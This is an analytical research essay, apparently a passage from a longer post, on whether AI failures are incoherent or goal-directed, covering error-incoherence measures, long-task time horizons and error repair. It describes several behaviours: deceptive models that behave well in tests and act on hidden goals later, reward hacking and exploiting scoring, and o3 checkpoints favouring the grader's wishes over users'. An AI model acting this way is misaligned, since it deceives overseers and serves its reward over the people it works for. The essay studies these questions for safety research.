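To test the exponential claim, an experimenter could vary the dimension and the structure of the problem separately, using 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and three kinds of optimizer to imitate. In the first, each coordinate moves independently toward its best value. In the second, a matrix mixes all the coordinates, but the rule is still linear. In the third, a pseudorandom function picks a separate route toward the target for each small region of the state space, so knowing the right step in one region doesn't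 help in the next.

The experiment should measure how much training a model needs before, say, 90% of its runs reach a small region around the target. If dimension alone causes exponential growth, this amount should grow exponentially for all three optimizers. If missing structure causes it, the amount should grow much more slowly for the first two.

Experiments that increase the number of dimensions need to control for text length, because more digits give the model more chances to get one wrong. At the original precision, each coordinate takes 14 tokens, seven for the position and seven for the step, so one training example grows from 56 tokens in four dimensions to 448 in 32. A comparison problem with 32 coordinates, 28 of which always stay at their best values, would show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

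The optimizer should also take shorter steps near the target, so that it can settle there. The models should sample their digits at random, with several runs from each start. The variance among runs from the same start would measure sampling noise, and the variance among the averages for different starts would measure incomplete contraction.

### Longer reasoning

The main experiments used models that were current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per task. For the multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three attempts with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as sampling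 noise.

On all three benchmarks, models were more incoherent on tasks where they used more tokens or actions on average. For Qwen3, the trend was nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

They also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, to control for harder questions taking longer. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent, meaning they agreed with each other less.

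This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for the range of answers that different amounts of reasoning can support. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. The correlation could still help predict failures, but it would come from the questions rather than from how models pursue goals.

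Experiments that deliberately change reasoning length give conflicting results. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models larger reasoning budgets, performance improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But they cite Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to continue by inserting the word "Wait" and found that outputs became more variable.

In newer models, the link between length and plain error depends on the test. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that reasoning models of all sizes typically write more tokens when they answer incorrectly. *HyperLogic* (2026) instead compared answers to logic problems of similar difficulty. For four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, wrong answers had longer reasoning than right ones on the easiest problems but shorter reasoning on the rest.

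*How Language Models Fail* (2026) used a model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether a single attempt would fail. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, the early part of the reasoning predicted failure best, as if the model had committed to a mistake, though for most of the 14 the early part's advantage was within the margin of error. In the other nine, the prediction kept improving until the end. The two groups did not differ systematically in length, so length can't be used to tell which kind of failure occurred.

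### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy MMLU questions and somewhat more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not. Bias and variance both fell with size, but variance fell more slowly than bias on the hardest questions.

RobertM argued that the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the cases where larger models are more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two are the imitation experiment and the survey, in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The third setting, where results were mixed, is the only one that measured the errors of full-sized language models.

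Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a deeper problem with the comparison. In the logarithmic version of the measure, if each run gives a single letter and the right letter is the most common, the bias almost vanishes and nearly all of the error counts as variance. They scored some invented results with the original code, for nine attempts at a question with three options:

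| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

For a whole set of questions, incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and answers the other 60 correctly seven times in ten. Its answer differs from its usual one 180 times and is wrong 580 times, so its incoherence is 0.31. The larger model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and answers the other 95 correctly nine times in ten. Its answer differs from its usual one only 95 times, but it is wrong only 145 times, so its incoherence is 0.66.

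Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, even on the hardest fifth of the questions. They note that the incoherence ratio can rise with accuracy while a model changes its answers less often, and that this alone could produce the reported trend. Using squared errors doesn't remove the effect, because the incoherence ratio for a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate.

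Months before this analysis, Sohl-Dickstein defended the ratio by saying that it is meant to describe what failures look like, not how many there are. In that sense the ratio is accurate, because most of the larger model's errors in the example are departures from what it usually does. But the result doesn't show that larger models are less consistent in the ordinary sense, and the four other measures suggest they are more consistent.

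The problem is less serious for the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. Lower accuracy tends to lower the incoherence ratio, but the ratio rose on these questions.

Averaging several answers reduces incoherence (variance divided by total error). Hägele and colleagues used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts for independent samples. If the bias² is 0.1 and the variance 0.3, averaging ten answers lowers the incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.13. Greater model size can also improve accuracy while raising incoherence, so a change in incoherence alone doesn't show whether accuracy has improved.

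### Repeated failures in 2026 models

Graham and colleagues also tested whether newer models contradict themselves. They asked 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen mainstream models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 1.06 positions per question. Models given extra training on narrow data, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more often. The questions required little reasoning, so this test does not replicate the length result, and Graham and colleagues say that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent.

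Evidence on agents comes from studies that repeat whole tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet agent five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent succeeded every time on 12 tasks, sometimes on another 12 and never on 63. Since 19.3% of runs succeeded, about 90% of the failed runs came from tasks on which the agent never succeeded. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, these figures imply an error incoherence of at most about 4%.

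*AgentLens* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern for a coding agent based on GLM-5.1. Over five runs, the agent passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Its incoherence must be between 19% and 61%, depending on how often it passed those 16. The evaluators chose a mid-range model to expose variation.

The contrast suggests that incoherence depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are for the model. An agent fails consistently when most tasks are far beyond its ability, but sometimes succeeds when many are near its limit. The 87-task results show that harder tasks don't necessarily make errors more incoherent, because a task can be hard enough to cause failure every time. One commenter had thought it obvious that they would, reasoning that difficulty causes mistakes but not consistent misalignment.

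Consistent failure on a task is not evidence that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may lack a skill that the task requires. It may also fail the task in five different ways, which a pass-or-fail score would count as identical.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests comparing agents more fairly by dividing the variance in outcomes by the largest variance possible at the same accuracy. For the 87 tasks, this ratio would be at most about 21%, when success is spread evenly across the 12 variable tasks. The ratio measures how repeatable the agent is, but not whether its failures share a direction.

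### Different runs and different goals

RobertM mainly objects that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent by this definition but could still be extremely capable and dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this would be a much better situation than the reverse. He argued that any unintended goal such a model pursued would vary across copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for models trained directly on a bad goal.

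The experiments are better evidence about differences between copies of a model than about changes in one copy over time. They compare the results of separate runs, so greater incoherence on longer tasks shows that long runs end in more varied ways. It doesn't show that a model changes its aim during a run. A ball released from a random point on a track with two dips may end up in either one, but it moves steadily toward one dip in each run. Similarly, a model could adopt a goal at random near the start of each run and then pursue it competently.

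Another co-author acknowledged this distinction in the same discussion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper measured. The paper didn't study consistency within a single transcript, which is a separate property.

A random choice near the start of a rollout can influence everything that follows, because the rollout keeps its earlier text. A model might therefore pursue a random goal competently, though one commenter doubted this because a model with so little fixed about its goal would probably choose another one later. An experimenter could test whether early choices persist by stopping runs halfway and continuing each one several times. If continuations of the same run end in similar places but those of different runs do not, the runs had largely settled on their course by the halfway point.

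Another objection is that the best behavior is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses its moves at random, and a measure that treats one fixed move as correct would count this as incoherence. This isn't a problem for GPQA or MMLU, where every question has one right answer. But it limits how far the measure can extend to games, negotiations and creative work, unless the target is a result, such as the long-run score, instead of a particular action.

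RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's behavior would show up as bias, because the model consistently achieves an outcome that nobody intended. This is true if the test includes the situations in which the model acts on its hidden goal. Otherwise, the test measures only the errors the model makes while cooperating.

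High variance can also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of earlier instructions, agents that never look for the information they need, and agents that have the relevant information but weigh it badly. It proposes repeating the instructions just before a decision, or giving the agent a way to ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. The author expects lost instructions to explain most of the incoherence in long runs, but offers only personal experience with coding agents as evidence. If repeating the goal does restore good behavior, the agent was able to pursue the goal but had lost track of it.

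Researchers also disagree about how much these experiments predict about far more capable systems. RobertM thinks the imitation experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in the types of error to predict better than thought experiments do, since trends in total loss have often held from toy systems up to large models. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the split between bias and variance follows equally reliable trends. The mixed results by model size give some reason to doubt that it does.

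### The revised blog post

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original blog post, saying that the team had put it together much more hastily than the paper and that parts of it were sloppy. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues specify throughout that the incoherence is in a model's errors. They now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures rather than "evidence". They also added a paragraph on the limits of their framework and replaced the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with a narrower statement about errors. They did not change the sentence about constraints growing exponentially with dimension.

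## When is it right to treat a rollout as optimization?

When two runs of a model end in different places, the model may have pursued different goals, or it may have made uncorrected mistakes while pursuing the same one. A system that makes mistakes can still reach its target reliably if it, or something in its environment, keeps correcting them.

### Errors and repairs

Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of steps, independently, and a task takes 1,000 steps. The chance that a run contains no error is

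0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. Now suppose that the model, another program or a person repairs each error with probability 0.5 at every later step. In the long run the system enters the error state as often as it leaves it:

0.01 × (share of time correct) = 0.5 × (share of time in error)

It is therefore in error about 2% of the time (0.01/0.51), however long the run. Both calculations use the same error rate per step. The 0.004% applies to a task that any error ruins, and the 2% applies to a task whose outcome depends only on its final state.

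Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. If 1% of errors are beyond repair, a permanent error occurs about once in 10,000 steps, and 90% of 1,000-step runs avoid one. If 10% of errors are beyond repair, only 37% of runs do.

Errors can also cause more errors. Suppose each outstanding error adds *a* to the expected number of new errors at the next step. On average,

next number of errors = 0.01 + (0.5 + a) × present number

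The average number of outstanding errors settles at 0.1 when a = 0.4 but grows by about 10% per step when a = 0.6. Long runs stay on course only if repair outpaces this growth, the same condition that keeps noise bounded in a contracting system.

### Evidence from long tasks

The argument that small errors must doom long runs assumes no repair. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put it as a formula, with assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never corrects itself, then the length of task it completes half the time is

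ln(0.5)/ln(p)

This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so even without repair, a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

They also tested whether accuracy stays constant across turns. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number assigned to each, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running sum. Without room to reason, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in over half of its runs within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling histories with wrong answers.

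This corresponds to a positive value of *a* in the formula above. An error in the text also stays there unless someone deletes it, so the repair rate is low. Removing earlier turns from the text reduced the effect, while asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate it.

Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Alternatively, the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their reasoning didn't refer to them. That would protect them from old errors but wouldn't show that they can find and repair one.

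Evidence on more realistic tasks comes mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the early data roughly fit a constant failure rate per minute of human time. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

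*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and the fitted rate fell for every model and even more steeply for humans. The decline could reflect recovery from errors, but the same curve can also arise when the failure rate stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent's chance of getting through each hour is always 90% on half of the tasks and always 10% on the other half. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, so its failure rate seems to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second.

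Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of this kind, however accurate, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it failed. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a follow-up, Zhao traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens.

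A model can therefore fail more often on long tasks because it has more to read, rather than because its errors accumulate or its goal changes. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to its level in short tasks. In practice, someone or something has to verify that halfway value.

Success rates also don't show whether an agent repairs its errors. An agent that errs at 1% of steps but repairs 99% of its errors has the same half-life, about 6,900 steps, as one that errs at 0.01% of steps and repairs nothing. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to examine the steps within runs, for instance by inserting an error and watching what the agent does.

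### The newest time horizons

Recent models complete tasks long enough to refute the claim that compounding errors make long runs impossible. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since extended its tests because its older tasks were too short for the best models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

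If a task of that length takes an agent 1,000 steps, a 50% success rate implies that it makes a permanent error at only about 0.07% of them. The agent probably repairs many of its errors, given the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

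Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

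### Progress that a checker can measure

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The author can split a theorem into lemmas, leave placeholders for missing proofs, and fill them in any order. If a theorem has 1,000 lemmas and the author proves each one correctly with probability 0.99, the chance that all 1,000 proofs are right is about 0.004% when nobody checks them. With a proof assistant checking each attempt, an author who succeeds one time in ten will finish after 10,000 attempts on average.

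Here V is the number of lemmas still without a proof. It never rises, and it falls by 0.1 per attempt on average, so the additive drift theorem applies. In real projects, the count can rise even when the work is going well, because an author may have to split a lemma into five or may discover that one is false. The remaining effort would be a better measure, but nobody knows it in advance. The checker does guarantee that a proved lemma stays proved as long as nobody changes the definitions, so a failed attempt takes time but doesn't undo earlier progress.

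Two projects from 2026 show how far this can go. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days.

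If each of those pages contained 30 steps, an author who made one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps would have less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of getting every step right. The published arguments contained errors, most of them minor, but the project still arrived at a complete proof. This is the kind of recovery from disturbance that Flint's definition requires.

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, so a mistake in the statement would lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some cases. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked training data. METR looks for runs that exploit the scoring and has people review the suspicious ones. Models are also poor substitutes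 for a checker, since *The Horizon Gap* reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information.

Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. These ratios are only a rough guide because the chart-based estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index and the tasks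 differ.

This gap may exist because the models rely on a checker during the run, or because they learned less about tasks that lack one, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply to them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving models checkable tasks but withholding the checker until the run is over. A sharp drop in success would mean that the models had been using the checker to correct their work during the run. If success held up, the models had learned in training to judge their own progress well enough without it.

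### The model or the team?

In the two proof projects, Flint's definition applies most naturally to the whole team, which includes the models, the checker, the stored files and the people in charge. The team moves toward a tiny target, a complete proof of one particular theorem, and it recovers from failed attempts. Part of its goal is specified outside the models, in the formal statement and the instructions.

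The choice of model still matters. A checker attached to a random text generator would almost never receive a valid proof, so the search would be like looking for a single 100-bit string. The project is feasible because the model proposes valid proofs often enough, and it only needs to succeed occasionally because the checker rejects the failures.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs tools, stores memory and handles failures. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list how to divide credit between the two as an open problem. Removing one component at a time gives a partial answer, but the components may depend on each other so strongly that no division of credit makes sense.

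*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment relevant to both memory and human direction. In its system, Engram, agents work one after another. Each agent tests ideas, saves its code and results, and writes a short digest of what it learned. The next agent starts with an empty context and can read the digest.

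Engram searched for a cheap way to copy large datasets between cloud data centers. With 71 locations, there are 2⁵⁰⁴¹⁰ possible configurations, too many to try one by one. Engram's best method cost $622, compared with $626 for the best human design, and on average Engram beat methods that gave agents no shared digest. Some competing methods repeatedly change a program and keep the variants with the best scores. They often discard a design that is temporarily worse but could lead to a better one, a familiar problem when every step must improve a fixed measure.

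Results were best when a person included one sentence in the prompt suggesting that the agents treat the problem as an optimization and then approximate it. Adding the full mathematical formulation brought no measurable improvement. The agents did the detailed work but didn't reliably come up with this strategy themselves.

We can treat a single rollout as optimization if it passes similar tests on its own. The experimenter names the target in advance, starts runs from many different states, and inserts errors into the text or files partway through. The runs should still reach the target, and changing the target should change where they end up. If the rollout passes only with a checker attached, the optimizing system includes the checker. A rollout can pass even if many of its steps look erratic. It counts as steady descent only if the drift condition also holds for a measure of progress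 chosen in advance.

### Does training supply the structure?

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a goal fixed in advance for the training process, which adjusts the weights. The trained model may get reward without representing it, through behaviors that happen to work in the training tasks, much as a ball reaches the bottom of a bowl without representing the bottom.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking that goes beyond habit. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

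This retargeting experiment changes what the model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes to match. A tendency to please the grader would produce a new behavior for each new belief, whereas a fixed habit would not depend on those beliefs. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a tendency that carries over to new situations. However, it comes from a single training run, and it shows which wishes models favor when wishes conflict, not whether they pursue one goal over thousands of steps.

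*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. To see how this could happen, suppose as a simplification that each update in which a strategy earns reward multiplies the odds of using it by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the odds of using a trick that works only there and the odds of using a general strategy have both risen about 21,000-fold. If the same 1,000 updates are split equally among 100 environments, the odds of using a trick that works in only one of them rise by about 10%, while those of using the general strategy still rise about 21,000-fold.

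A general strategy links the model's behavior across many states, so training doesn't have to get each state right separately. This kind of structure can prevent difficulty from growing exponentially. It makes goal-directed behavior easier to learn than the number of constraints suggests, but it doesn't favor the intended goal over every other one. "Do what the user meant" and "do what the grader will reward" are both general strategies, and training can't separate them where they lead to the same actions. Researchers could measure the predicted effect of variety by training several models with equal compute on different numbers of environments, then applying Højmark and colleagues' test.

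### Competing readings of the risk

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They therefore want more research on badly specified training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Their finding that errors become more incoherent with longer reasoning supports their expectation, subject to the qualifications on their measure. The expectation would gain further support if long runs by current models failed in unrelated ways, if restarting from a verified midpoint removed most failures, and if teaching a model new beliefs about its grader had little effect on how it fails.

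Critics reply that a system must be coherent to do useful long tasks. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found the paper's premise ridiculous in an industry that competes on METR's time horizons, and argued that a system must stay coherent throughout a long chain of inference to solve new problems. RobertM adds that AI companies are already making the "considerable effort" that Hägele and colleagues think coherent optimization would take.

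The time horizons support the critics on successful runs but are much weaker evidence about failures, because a model can cut its failure rate from 50% to 5% while the remaining failures have unrelated outcomes. Some of the coherence may also come from the harness. The critics' case would be stronger if models in a minimal harness, without a checker or reminders, returned to their task after a distraction or an inserted error. To show that the same coherence makes failures dangerous, the critics would also want evidence that failed runs converge on the same unintended outcome, especially one that benefits from planning.

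Another commenter in the same discussion thinks a system can be capable and dangerous without one fixed goal. The commenter distinguishes a system's ability to combine many things from how well its parts work together relative to how well they could. Someone who learns theorems superficially from a textbook can solve more problems, but their knowledge is less integrated than before. People also take up new projects without requiring each to serve a grand purpose. Yet humans are far more dangerous to other species than a nematode worm is, even if the worm's few behaviors fit together better. On this view, a much more capable system is dangerous if it has opinions about how things should be.

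This reading would gain support if a system pursued each of its projects competently but no simple goal predicted its choices across them. MacDermott and colleagues' score could help test this, since it would be high for each project's goal and low for any goal the projects might share. If instead one simple goal predicted the system's choices in very different projects, including choices where it had to trade that goal off against its instructions, the older picture of a single-minded optimizer would fit better.

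All three readings could be right about the same model. It could finish week-long tasks, fail in scattered ways when it fails, and have no goal that unites its tasks. Error incoherence would then be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, because the worst harm might come from a run that succeeded at a harmful task.
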